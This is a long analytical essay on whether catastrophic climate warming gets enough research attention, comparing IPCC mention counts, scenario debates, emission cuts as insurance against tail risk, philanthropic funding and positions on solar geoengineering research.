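Both studies measure attention rather than spending. Repeating a temperature target takes no research, while a single ice-sheet model can take years of work and produce a few sentences in an IPCC report. A 14 per cent share of mentions therefore can't be converted into a share of research budgets or replace the missing tally of spending on extreme warming.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, object that the IPCC also overemphasises catastrophic scenarios, including the one with the highest emissions. Kemp and colleagues reply that counting high-emission scenarios is a poor way to judge how well anyone has studied catastrophe, because a scenario specifies emissions but not how societies would cope. This is a fair point, but it also weakens the temperature counts, because if societies could collapse at 2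 °C, a report that never mentions 5 °C might still cover the danger well.

Kemp and colleagues cite better evidence in *Climate Endgame*, from a review of research on climate and health. Of 2,143 papers, mostly published between 1985 and 2013, only 189, or 9 per cent, had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of wider breakdowns involving migration, famine or conflict. The review is old and covers one field, but it directly measures how often papers discussed severe outcomes.

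Nigel Arnell of the University of Reading, an outside scientist, agreed that researchers had underemphasised catastrophe, but he thought there were more studies of high emissions than Kemp and colleagues recognised. He said these studies tended to cover direct impacts and leave out how one crisis leads to another (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios*, 2022).

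### Why scientists might avoid the worst cases

Kemp and colleagues give several reasons for the emphasis on lower temperatures. Governments have set targets of 1.5 and 2 °C, and researchers study what governments ask about. Climate scientists also tend to "err on the side of least drama", and the IPCC's need for consensus reinforces their caution. Studying interacting risks is more realistic than studying one hazard at a time, but harder. Jehn and colleagues add that well-funded misinformation campaigns have for years accused climate scientists of alarmism, which probably made them more careful.

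None of these researchers tested the explanations against one another, but the timing fits the explanation based on targets better. Governments formally adopted the 2 °C goal in 2010, and the balance of mentions changed in the next assessment. A cautious culture could reduce attention to extremes in every report, but it does not easily explain why the first four assessments were evenly balanced and the last two were not. If targets are the main cause, the shift may partly reflect what governments want to know, and more money for tail research would not necessarily change what the IPCC covers.

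### The Climate Endgame agenda

Kemp and colleagues propose four lines of research:

- **Extreme states of the Earth.** Researchers would map what a very hot planet might look like over the long term, find its tipping points, and work out whether crossing one makes others more likely.
- **Mass illness and death.** The main suspects are famine, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases spread by insects and other carriers. Health models would need to cover higher temperatures, longer periods and indirect causes, such as deaths after a jump in food prices.
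- **Fragile societies.** Historians and social scientists would study why some societies broke down under fairly small changes in climate and others did not. Economists have written a great deal about the middling costs of warming and much less about whether it could set off a global financial crisis.
- **Integrated catastrophe assessments.** These would combine the other three with dangers such as war and new weapons. Researchers could adapt models of the 2007–2008 financial crisis and run a standard set of disasters through them to see which regions would run short of food.

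They also wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change, which none of its fourteen special reports had covered by 2022. They hoped it would prompt research, as the special report on 1.5 °C of warming had.

The proposed research would be useful only if it changed decisions, and Kemp and colleagues suggest several ways it could. Some planners rank policies by their worst outcomes, so they need to know what those outcomes are. Estimates of the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide are also sensitive to the tail. In some studies, adding tipping points to economic models raised the best carbon price as much as eightfold. Governments could sign a treaty whose stricter commitments take effect when early warning signs appear. Kemp and colleagues also recall that in 1983 the idea of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would chill the planet, strengthened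 public support for disarmament. The comparison is encouraging, though they acknowledge mixed evidence on whether frightening messages motivate people.

This research could also inform decisions about solar geoengineering, which Kemp and colleagues are wary of. Spraying particles into the stratosphere might improve the typical outcome but make the worst outcome worse than the warming it offsets, mainly because temperatures would rebound if spraying stopped. Kemp and colleagues want research on catastrophe partly so that governments can compare the risks of geoengineering with those of warming.

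Funders have begun to pay for parts of this agenda. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Planning for Catastrophic Climate Risk* describes a project to produce "integrated catastrophe assessments" (the term Kemp and colleagues used), an updatable database of extreme risks, and frameworks for emergency decisions.

### The funders' version

Mike Schroepfer, founder of the climate philanthropy Outlier Projects, makes a more practical case in Stanford PACS's *How Philanthropy Can Help Tackle the Worst-Case Climate Change Scenarios*. He calls cutting emissions "critical and insufficient" because the carbon dioxide already in the air would leave the planet dangerously warm even if emissions stopped tomorrow, and the world is on course to overshoot the Paris targets. Some of the worst outcomes, such as the collapse of glaciers, could therefore happen even if efforts to cut emissions succeed.

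He thinks governments, businesses and philanthropists have overlooked two needs. One is better forecasting of whether a collapse would happen and how fast. A coastal city that will lose its port in 300 years can move gradually, but one that has only 50 years must start building now. The other is safe and effective ways to limit the damage, tested before anyone has to use them. This argument depends much less on very high emissions than Jehn and colleagues' comparison at 700 parts per million does.

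The talks that Outlier Projects has organised for other funders since 2025 illustrate what it considers overlooked. In one session of the *Funder Learning Series*, the glaciologist Brent Minchew presented forecasts of 4 to 7 feet of sea-level rise by 2100, against about 2 feet in the IPCC's projections. The difference would affect how high to build a sea wall. In another session, Laurie Laybourn of the Strategic Climate Risks Initiative discussed "derailment risk", the possibility that worsening disasters will absorb the money and political attention needed to cut emissions. If he is right, waiting for clearer evidence of danger could leave societies less able to respond.

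Schroepfer prefers to fund small, dedicated teams. He supports Reflective and the Arête Glacier Initiative, which studies whether anyone could slow the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. He also supports Spark, which works on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and Carbon to Sea, which funds research on making seawater more alkaline so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. Carbon to Sea has raised more than $50 million, more than solar geoengineering receives in a year. Most of Spark's and Carbon to Sea's work is mitigation under the IPCC's definition, so Schroepfer regards both tail research and underfunded parts of mainstream climate work as neglected.

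Renaissance Philanthropy takes a similar position in *Beyond Loss and Damage*, where it calls preventing catastrophe a missing "fourth leg" of climate action, alongside mitigation, adaptation and carbon removal. It is more pessimistic than Schroepfer about the existing three, which it thinks are very unlikely to succeed in time.

Both funders support the kind of work they describe as neglected, so they are not neutral judges, though they may know the field's unmet needs better than outsiders do. Schroepfer tells other philanthropists that funding this work is among the "highest-leverage" investments they can make, but he doesn't estimate what another dollar would achieve or compare that with spending the dollar on cutting emissions.

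## The view that the worst cases already get enough study

Jehn and colleagues concluded that researchers neglect high warming, based on a count of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports. Burgess and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion by counting emission scenarios instead. In the impacts volumes of the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments, the two scenarios with the highest emissions, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, make up roughly half of all scenario mentions, and their share in the underlying research is similar. Burgess and colleagues agree that catastrophe deserves study, but they say most experts now consider these two scenarios implausible, and they worry that more emphasis on catastrophe would crowd out research on more likely futures.

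### What the scenarios assume

A climate model needs a figure for future emissions, so modellers share a standard set of scenarios. Warin and Bisson (2026) call these "what-if explorations rather than forecasts" in *AI-assisted longitudinal comparison of scenario knowledge representation in IPCC synthesis reports*.

RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway". The number after it is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human activity adds to the climate by 2100. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts, so 8.5 watts equals the effect of a little more than two doublings. With a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, that would eventually warm the planet by more than 6 °C. Because the oceans take up heat slowly, only 4 to 5 °C of that warming would happen by 2100.

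The newer scenarios add a "shared socioeconomic pathway", or SSP, which describes population, economic growth and energy use. SSP5-8.5 has fast growth powered by fossil fuels. SSP3-7.0 has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100. Burgess and colleagues think SSP2-4.5 is a more plausible high-end path, and the IPCC gives it a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. The scenarios for the next IPCC reports no longer include emissions as high as RCP8.5's, according to Resilience's *Fact-checking Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* (2026).

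Even researchers who doubted RCP8.5 had a practical reason to use it, because a strong push on the climate has effects that are easier to tell apart from natural variation in the weather. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke estimated from a Google Scholar search that about 20 studies a day used RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 in 2022. Such a search also counts papers that only mention a scenario, but even half that number would be a large literature.

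Studies of an implausible scenario can still be useful. As Kemp and colleagues point out, the same temperatures could follow from lower emissions if the climate responds more strongly than expected, or if emissions continue for longer. Much of what a study finds about a world 4 °C warmer would apply however the warming came about, though not all of it, because carbon dioxide affects crops and seawater directly as well as through heat.

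The same reasoning weakens one of Burgess and colleagues' criticisms. They object that Kemp and colleagues relied on SSP3-7.0, the scenario behind the estimate that 2 billion people would live in extreme heat by about 2070. Warming in that scenario reaches 2.8 °C by then. Climate Action Tracker projects about 2.7 °C in 2100 under current policies, so similar heat would arrive roughly thirty years later. The number of people exposed would also depend on population growth, which Kemp and colleagues assumed to be fairly high.

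### Why the two counts disagree

Early critics of Jehn and colleagues' study thought its search had missed research that names a scenario instead of a temperature. The fifth assessment's volume on impacts used RCP8.5, which implies 4 to 5 °C of warming, in many of its charts, including those on crop yields, floods and species loss. The critics accepted that little research covered warming above 5 °C, but denied that this was true of the whole range above 3 °C.

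This probably explains why the two groups describe the same volumes so differently. Jehn and colleagues say the research gap is a bigger problem in the reports on impacts, where Burgess and colleagues found that extreme scenarios are used heavily. Both findings could be correct if scientists writing about impacts mostly refer to scenarios by name, and most of the temperatures mentioned come from governments' targets.

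Counting studies by scenario can also hide gaps in research on higher warming, because each scenario could lead to a range of temperatures. A researcher who uses the central estimate for SSP2-4.5 studies a world about 2.7 °C warmer and learns little about the 3.5 °C of warming that the same emissions might cause.

The critics also complained that the probabilities were out of date. Jehn and colleagues cited a 2020 reassessment of climate sensitivity but took their probabilities from Wagner and Weitzman's 2015 book. Since 2015, expected emissions have fallen and estimates of very high sensitivity have become less likely.

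A rough calculation that treats SSP2-4.5's warming range for 2100 as a bell curve puts the chance of exceeding 3 °C at about 30 per cent, compared with the two thirds that Jehn and colleagues used for 700 parts per million. Temperatures of 3 °C and above received just over 10 per cent of mentions, so they would still be under-represented, but by a factor of about three instead of six. At 6 °C the gap would vanish, because a bell curve gives such warming almost no chance this century, though a fatter tail or a horizon beyond 2100 would bring some of it back. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that researchers neglect 6 °C than against the claim that they neglect 3 °C.

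### High warming and catastrophe are different subjects

Kemp and colleagues reply that Burgess and colleagues confuse high warming with catastrophe. Most studies of a scenario's impacts cover only direct damage. They rarely trace how one failure causes another, how damage might lead to conflict, or what would follow if the climate crossed a tipping point.

Agronomists might simulate maize farming under RCP8.5, with 4.5 °C of warming, and find that yields fall by 30 per cent. Burgess and colleagues would be right to count this as a study of a very hot world, but it would not examine societal collapse. Researchers studying collapse would have to work out which exporters would close their borders, how far prices would rise, which governments could still afford imports, and what would happen in countries that could not. Another team might ask those questions about simultaneous harvest failures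 at 2 °C. The table shows how the two imaginary studies would appear in different counts.

| What is counted | Maize yields at 4.5 °C | Export bans and unrest at 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the highest-emission scenarios | Counted | Not counted |
| Mentions of temperatures above 3 °C | Counted only if the authors state the temperature | Not counted |
| Studies that follow harm into society | Not counted | Counted |

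The evidence on the last row favours Kemp and colleagues. Besides the review in which only 9 per cent of health papers discussed extreme or systemic harm, they cite a study that mapped research on how climate change and food insecurity contribute to deaths, conflict and emigration. The mapping study drew on 41 studies, about two days' worth of the papers on the highest-emission scenarios in Pielke's search. The comparison is loose, since the mapping study chose its sources more strictly than a search engine would. Kemp and colleagues also note that the sixth assessment identified 15 parts of the climate system that could tip, but had very few publications on catastrophic scenarios to assess.

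Economic estimates have the same limitation. Burgess and colleagues cite projections that the warming in SSP2-4.5 would reduce world output in 2100 by 2 to 15 per cent. They add that income per person would more than double in most countries even on the most pessimistic of the standard economic pathways. An economy that doubled and then lost 15 per cent would still be 70 per cent larger than today's. Kemp and colleagues reply that economic models with well-known flaws are a poor guide to extreme risk. Burgess and colleagues took their range from a statistical comparison of countries instead, but that method is also poorly suited to estimating catastrophe because its data include no global collapse. These figures give reason to expect that most people will be richer in 2100, but they largely don't measure the chance of a breakdown.

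Kemp and colleagues describe five layers of risk, assume each has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and put the total at about 5 per cent. Pielke calls this a mistake and multiplies the five chances together to get 1 in 10 billion. Their figure is right if a failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe, and his is right if all five must fail independently. The dispute shows that work is missing on how the risks combine.

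Neither assumption seems realistic. High emissions alone would not cause a collapse if the climate responded weakly and societies coped, but a collapse would hardly require everything to go wrong. If any two failures were enough, the same 1 per cent chances would give a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The layers also affect one another, as Kemp and colleagues acknowledge, since a hotter climate puts more strain on fragile states. Choosing between these numbers would take research on how failures combine, which few studies have examined.

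### Whether more emphasis would do harm

Burgess and colleagues warn that fear of catastrophe can lead to bad policy. Alarming and inaccurate forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. They also suggest that climate catastrophism may be harming young people's mental health, and cite an international survey in which 45 per cent of respondents said thoughts about climate change affected their daily lives. Kemp and colleagues reply that false reassurance is dangerous too, and that informed public discussion of extreme risks would cause less distress than ignorance or speculation.

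These arguments are mainly about how people publicise and use research. The population forecasts were wrong, which is a reason to examine frightening claims carefully before governments act on them. The survey does not show whether scientific studies, news coverage or the weather caused the distress.

The history of nuclear winter research is also weaker evidence for Kemp and colleagues' case than they suggest, because knowing more about a catastrophe can support opposite policies. They credit the research with strengthening the movement for disarmament, but Pielke quotes the historian Lawrence Badash, who found that the Reagan administration used it to justify its arms build-up.

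Burgess and colleagues show that extreme scenarios account for a large share of scenario mentions, but they offer no evidence that work on societal collapse would crowd out the study of moderate warming by drawing away money or people. That risk seems greatest if new funding pays for more simulations under RCP8.5. Grants to historians of famine or researchers on financial crises would compete with other kinds of work.

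### How summaries and newspapers select from the evidence

Published research also differs from what the public hears about it. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used AI language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten major American and British news outlets. They compared claims at two steps, first when the IPCC's lead authors and member governments turn the Technical Summary into the shorter Summary for Policymakers, and then when newspapers report on the shorter version.

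At both steps, claims moved towards the more severe end of the evidence but stayed within the ranges the IPCC accepts. Most of the shift came from emphasising the larger figures in a range. Leaving out uncertainty contributed less, and choosing worst-case emission scenarios contributed almost nothing. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets behaved similarly.

The last of these causes may matter more than the scores suggest. Pielke points out in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that some of the IPCC's ranges span several scenarios, such as 0.28 to 1.01 metres of sea-level rise by 2100. A journalist who writes "up to a metre" has picked a high-emission scenario without naming it, and the method would count this as an emphasis on larger figures.

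The shift also appears modest. By Pielke's account, it was between 4 and 13 per cent of the maximum possible at the first step, and news coverage added another 5 to 9 per cent. The study is a working paper, and its scoring method may itself be biased. *AI sees climate change as "hotter" than experts do* (Tamang, 2025) reports that GPT models tend to overestimate climate impacts relative to the IPCC's stated confidence. If a model exaggerates both claims in a pair equally, much of the error cancels, but it may not treat a cautious technical sentence and a vivid headline in the same way.

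Pielke thinks these findings refute the idea that climate scientists "err on the side of least drama". They do count against it at the summary stage, but Galiani and colleagues started from the Technical Summary, so they could not detect caution in the underlying research. A newspaper might also exaggerate a forecast of crop losses even though nobody has studied the famine that could follow. The findings therefore support Burgess and colleagues' complaint about public discussion more than their claim that catastrophe already gets enough study.

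### What a fair measure would count

A fair measure would count studies, or preferably the money and working time spent on them, instead of words in a report. Someone would have to record how much global warming each study assumed, converting scenario names into temperatures, and whether the study stopped at physical changes or went on to direct damage, effects on other countries and industries, or how governments and populations responded. Research on events after 2100 would need its own entry, because Kemp and colleagues think the usual cut-off at that year hides much of the long-term danger.

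People disagree about where "extreme" warming begins, so the results should give a separate figure for each degree, which would let readers apply whichever threshold they accept. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* accuses scientists and advocates of moving the threshold for catastrophe from 5 to 3 °C as forecasts of warming fell. Kemp and colleagues defend 3 °C partly because the IPCC now rates all five of its broad categories of concern as high or very high risk between 2 and 3 °C.

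A large number of papers can also leave an important question open if many of them repeat similar work. Researchers would probably learn less from the hundredth simulation of maize under RCP8.5 than from the first good study of export bans.

Finally, the tally needs a benchmark, and the choice between probability and expected harm makes a large difference. If the only possible outcomes were 2 and 4 °C of warming, and 2 °C were ten times as likely, research on 4 °C would get 9 per cent of the effort under a probability benchmark. Under an expected-harm benchmark, it would get 29 per cent if harm grows with the square of warming and 44 per cent if harm grows with the cube.

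## The view that ordinary emission cuts are spending on the worst cases

Cutting emissions makes a climate catastrophe less likely, while the research that Kemp and Burgess and their colleagues disagree about does not do so by itself. When a wind farm replaces a coal plant, less carbon dioxide builds up in the air, and the chances of 3 °C and 6 °C of warming both fall. On this view, comparing funding for solar geoengineering with climate finance is misleading if it implies that only the geoengineering money addresses the worst cases. Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, goes further, giving examples in which preventing extreme warming is the main reason to hold down greenhouse gases and lowering the most likely temperature is perhaps only a secondary one.

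### How a modest cut removes most of the tail

Eventual warming equals climate sensitivity multiplied by the number of times carbon dioxide has doubled from its pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million:

warming = *S* × log₂(*C* ÷ 280)

Here *S* is the sensitivity and *C* the concentration. Suppose *S* has a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve and its tail is longer on the hot side. If the median is 3 °C and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.31, *S* has a 90 per cent chance of lying between 1.8 and 5 °C. That is close to the IPCC's range of 2 to 5 °C, which draws on past climates, recent warming and the physics of feedbacks.

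At 700 parts per million, as in Wagner and Weitzman's estimate, warming passes 6 °C if the sensitivity is above 4.5 °C. At 550 parts per million, or 0.97 doublings of carbon dioxide, warming passes 6 °C only if the sensitivity is above 6.2 °C, which is much less likely.

| | At 700 parts per million | At 550 parts per million | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median warming | 4.0 °C | 2.9 °C | 26% |
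| Chance of passing 4 °C | 49% | 16% | 68% |
| Chance of passing 6 °C | 9% | 1% | 89% |
| Chance of passing 8 °C | 1.2% | 0.06% | 95% |

The lower concentration reduces every possible temperature by the same 26 per cent. Because probabilities shrink quickly above the median, this brings most of the outcomes that were above 6 °C under that threshold. Expected harm falls by 46 per cent if harm grows with the square of warming, and by 60 per cent if it grows with the cube.

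The size of the effect depends on the shape of the tail. Weitzman used a wider distribution, with a 15 per cent chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C, and tried three tail shapes. Reducing the concentration from 700 to 550 parts per million lowered the chance of passing 6 °C from 14 to 1 per cent with a thin tail, from 14 to 3 per cent with a lognormal one, and from 15 to 6 per cent with a fat one. Emission cuts therefore remove the smallest share of the risk when the tail is fat, which is when the risk is most worrying. Even with a fat tail, the chance of extreme warming falls by 60 per cent, more than twice the percentage fall in median warming.

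Further cuts also reduce the risk by less once the concentration is fairly low. In the example, going from 550 to 450 parts per million can lower the chance of passing 6 °C by at most one percentage point, because the chance at 550 is already only 1 per cent. With Weitzman's fat tail, the same step lowers it from 6 to 2 per cent. So two people who agree that past cuts have provided a lot of protection can still disagree about how much the next ones will provide.

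### What the formula leaves out

These are temperatures that the planet would approach over centuries at a steady concentration, not forecasts for 2100. The concentrations are in carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Weitzman estimates that a world with 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide would have about 750 on this scale.

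The formula leaves out tipping points. Sensitivity in this sense covers fast feedbacks, such as changes in clouds, but omits slow ones, such as the release of carbon from the seabed. Weitzman thinks a broader measure, which includes the slow feedbacks and is presumably higher, may be more relevant over about 150 years. If he is right, both columns of the table understate the danger.

### Emission cuts as insurance

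Weitzman calls keeping greenhouse gas concentrations low a form of insurance, though he concedes that the word does not quite fit. An insurer can compensate a household after a fire, but no payout could make up for 12 °C of warming. Emission cuts are closer to fireproofing, since they make the disaster less likely.

How much to pay for this protection depends on how bad the disaster would be. A standard economic formula assumes that damage grows roughly with the square of warming. It puts the loss at 8 per cent of the world's consumption for 6 °C of warming and 26 per cent for 12 °C. Weitzman considers these figures far too low and proposes 50 and 99 per cent, partly because one study found that warming of 11 to 12 °C would expose more than half of today's population to potentially lethal heat at least once a year. At 750 parts per million and with a lognormal distribution for climate sensitivity,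 the chance of losing more than half of consumption is about 0.1 per cent under the standard formula and 19 per cent under his. He admits that "all damage functions are made up" for extreme warming. The case for calling emission cuts insurance therefore depends on a damage estimate that nobody can check, although the probabilities in the table do not depend on it.

The cost of cutting emissions to avoid the worst damage is also uncertain. *Trapped Between Two Tails*, a modelling study of carbon targets of 500 and 450 parts per million, found that the looser target left a longer tail of severe damage, but that the stricter one could have a long tail of high costs. The long tail of costs arises when the new technologies all suit the same few uses, so a breakthrough in one does little to fill gaps elsewhere. The 500 target was worth its cost in a broad range of futures. The 450 target was worthwhile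 only if damage was worse than economists usually assume, several technologies became much cheaper, or people gave great weight to the distant future.

### What the Paris pledges did to the chance of 4 °C

Before the Paris climate conference, Fawcett, Iyer and colleagues (2015) estimated that governments' pledges would greatly reduce the chance of extreme warming but only slightly improve the chance of staying below 2 °C. They assumed that countries would keep their promises up to 2030 and then continue to cut emissions per unit of economic output at a similar pace. The chance of passing 4 °C in 2100 was 75 per cent lower than with weak policies and 80 per cent lower than with none. The chance of staying below 2 °C rose from almost nothing to 8 per cent.

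A later study found that the stronger pledges governments made in 2021 lowered the chance of 4 °C of warming from 10 per cent to almost nothing, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *New Climate Pledges, if Fulfilled, Now Significantly More Likely to Prevent Worst* (2021).

Both studies estimate what pledges would achieve if governments kept them and then did as much or more. It is now less certain that governments will do so. The UN Environment Programme expects 2.6 °C of warming if countries meet their current pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, and 2.8 °C under existing policies, the Mail & Guardian reports. The outlook is worse than a year ago, partly because the United States has left the Paris Agreement, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* (2026). Ending the estimates at 2100 also makes the pledges look more effective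 than they are. Fawcett and colleagues warn that the chance of extreme warming could be much higher after that date unless emissions fall quickly to zero.

### The Founders Pledge version

If the purpose of cutting emissions is to reduce risk, some cuts are worth more than others. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, runs a Climate Fund on this principle. *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* (Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh, 2021) argues that donors should try to minimise damage, not simply emissions. In one economic model it cites, damage grows about fivefold between 1.5 and 3 °C and about eightfold between 3 and 6 °C. Lowering warming from 5 to 4.5 °C is therefore worth more than lowering it from 3 to 2.5 °C, and about three times as much if damage grows with the cube of warming.

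If the world becomes very hot, it will probably be because governments abandoned their climate policies, wind and solar power stalled, or poorer countries grew rich on fossil fuels. A donor can look now for projects that would still work in those conditions.

Suppose there is a one in three chance that renewables stall. A grant to promote solar power would avoid 9 million tonnes of emissions if renewables do well and 3 million if they stall. A grant for advanced geothermal power would avoid 3 million if renewables do well and 9 million if they stall. The solar grant avoids more on average, 7 million tonnes against 5 million. But if each tonne does three times as much harm in the hotter world where renewables stall, the geothermal grant is worth more. Its average benefit equals that of avoiding 11 million tonnes in the cooler world, against 9 million for the solar grant.

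Ackva's *How philanthropy can drive systematic climate risk reduction* applies this reasoning to three risks. The fund supports conservative groups that favour clean energy, to guard against political reversals. In 2024 these groups were receiving about 30 million dollars a year, and their progressive counterparts at least ten times as much. The fund also backs sources that run around the clock, such as nuclear and geothermal power, in case wind and solar fall short. Finally, it supports work to help fast-growing economies avoid locking in fossil fuels, such as replacing the coal boilers in young power stations with a low-carbon source of heat.

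According to Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025*, the fund granted 38.8 million dollars in 2025, more than half of the 67.5 million it had granted since 2020, and planned to grant at least 40 million in 2026. It may exceed that plan, because Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026) announces a new gift of 60 million dollars and an aim to spend every donation within a year. The fund now grants almost as much each year as the world spends on solar geoengineering.

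The largest grant of 2025, 22.8 million dollars, went through DEPLOY/US, an organisation that distributes money to American conservative groups. Another grant, of 1 million dollars, helped eight such groups defend the Loan Programs Office, a government lender to new energy technologies, and Congress kept the office. Founders Pledge counts this as a success for the groups but does not estimate what Congress would have done without them. Founders Pledge did anticipate the risk, since it began funding this work in 2023, before Donald Trump won re-election.

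Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund* page says the fund plans for worst-case scenarios, but its worst cases differ from Weitzman's. Ackva looks at warming by 2100 and concludes that futures with 2 to 3 °C matter most because they are both likely and harmful, while those above 4 °C are too improbable to dominate. The fund mainly protects against the failure of policies and technologies. An unexpectedly sensitive climate would make every tonne of avoided emissions more valuable, but would not give a donor a reason to prefer geothermal power to solar.

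### Warming that cuts can no longer prevent

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that cutting emissions mostly prevents further warming and does little to reverse past warming. Weitzman cites a study in which emissions stop after the concentration reaches 800 parts per million. The concentration is still about 650 a century later and about 500 after a thousand years. He takes this as a reason to cut early, since nobody can wait for proof of disaster and then quickly undo the damage. But the slow decline also limits what cuts can do about dangers that are already close.

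The world has warmed by about 1.4 °C, and the Environment Programme considers warming above 1.5 °C unavoidable. Even limiting the peak to 1.7 to 1.8 °C would require emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, the Mail & Guardian reports. Countries' pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent.

If an ice sheet's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 °C of warming, a peak of 2.6 °C is certain to cross it, while a peak of 1.8 °C has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. Emission cuts that lowered the peak from 2.6 to 1.8 °C would provide far more protection than any research programme plausibly could, but no feasible cut would remove the remaining 30 per cent. A country that wants protection against the remaining risk needs sea walls, carbon removal on a huge scale or, if it proves safe enough, geoengineering.

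Emission cuts also take a long time to lower peak warming. Eliminating five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate would lower it by only about 0.1 °C. In the earlier example, lowering the median by that amount, from 2.9 to 2.8 °C, reduces the chance of eventually passing 6 °C by about a quarter, but it has no effect on an ice sheet that has already begun to collapse.

### What cuts do not reveal

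A solar farm lowers the chance of crossing a tipping point but doesn't help locate it. In the ice sheet example, better measurements might show that the threshold is above 2.3 °C or that the planet is about to cross it. Either finding would help a coastal city decide when to build its sea wall.

The insurance argument depends on tail research. Weitzman needed the study of lethal heat to explain why 12 °C would be catastrophic. For 6 °C, he relied on a survey of 52 experts, whose answers implied that about three of five possible tipping points would be crossed. Without such work, nobody could say how much protection emission cuts provide or how much they are worth paying for. A large budget for emission cuts can therefore raise the value of tail research, and vice versa.

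### Equipment that people would have bought anyway

A purchase reduces tail risk only if it lowers emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Some buyers of solar panels and electric cars would choose them on price alone. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reports that even the projection with no new climate policies showed lower emissions in 2021 than earlier estimates had, largely because investors had moved away from coal and renewable energy had become cheaper. Part of the fall in tail risk would therefore have happened without new pledges.

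However, past climate spending helped cause those lower prices. Ackva and colleagues argue that German support for solar power cut emissions far more abroad than at home, because it helped make panels cheap for everyone. A product that people would now buy without a subsidy may be cheap because of subsidies twenty years ago. Those earlier subsidies account for some of today's protection, but another subsidy for the same product would not necessarily achieve as much.

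Some spending has no effect on total emissions even when it pays for a cut that would not otherwise have happened. If a law caps the emissions of a whole industry, paying one factory to go below its limit may only allow another to emit more. Ackva and colleagues therefore look for projects that achieve more than existing policy would. They found that philanthropists tended instead to favour popular technologies that were already succeeding. They estimate that heavy industry, whose emissions are among the hardest to cut, received about 2 per cent of climate philanthropy in 2021.

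The total protection could still be large. Even if only a tenth of the $1.9 trillion spent on mitigation in 2024 changed what people bought, that would be $190 billion, more than 4,000 times the annual funding for solar geoengineering. But a donor deciding where to give the next million dollars needs to know whether it would cause additional emission cuts. If it only helped pay for a solar farm that a utility already planned to build, it would add no protection against the worst cases.

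## The view that geoengineering research should stay small or stop

Critics of solar geoengineering think governments have had good reasons to spend little on it, and that the recent growth in funding is a mistake. A donor might instead conclude that it deserves far more money, because emission cuts cannot remove the whole risk of crossing a tipping point. *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), from the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, sets out the critics' case. More than 600 academics support the group's proposed treaty against the technology. The Heinrich Böll Foundation argues along similar lines in its preface to Sanborn and Sapinski's funding study.

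### What the critics want to stop

Under the proposed treaty, states would not fund development of the technology, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents. They would also promise not to deploy anything that others develop, and not to support geoengineering as a policy option in international bodies. Climate and atmospheric science could continue. The Böll Foundation goes further and asks funders to end all support for solar geoengineering.

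The difference matters most for computer modelling, which accounts for two thirds of the research grants that Sanborn and Sapinski found. Modelling how particles behave in the stratosphere is ordinary atmospheric science, but modelling to compare spraying strategies looks more like development. The treaty's organisers don't say exactly which models count as development, though they doubt that better models would settle the questions they care about.

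Others would restrict research less. The Climate Overshoot Commission, chaired by former World Trade Organization head Pascal Lamy, proposed a moratorium on deployment and on large, risky outdoor experiments. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the commission wanted the pause to last until scientists had researched the methods thoroughly. *Solar Radiation Modification*, a 2025 note by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) for its staff, accepts small field studies under strict and transparent oversight.

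| Position | Models and laboratory work | Small outdoor tests | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Böll Foundation | End funding | End funding | No |
| Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement | Climate science may continue, but no public money for development | No | No |
| Climate Overshoot Commission | Yes | Outside the moratorium | Not for now |
| UNEP | Yes, as limited inquiry | Yes, under strict oversight | Not for now |
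| UK government | Pays for them | Pays for five | No plans |

### How research could lead to use

Critics fear that small outdoor tests would lead to full deployment. A small test produces little useful data, so scientists ask for a larger one, and each step creates staff, equipment and companies that depend on the next. Sanborn and Sapinski argue that the tests would keep growing until full deployment, because natural variation in the weather would hide the effect of anything smaller. An experiment that showed what a deployment would do to the climate would have to match its location, quantity and duration, which would make it a deployment.

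The quantities support part of this argument. According to POST, small outdoor tests release between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne of material, and intermediate ones up to 1,000 tonnes. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by roughly half a degree for a year or two. A 1,000-tonne test would be about 15,000 times smaller, too small to show how the climate responds. It could still answer narrower questions, such as whether particles clump together or how they react with ozone. Bad results could end interest in a method, so a small test does not have to lead to a larger one.

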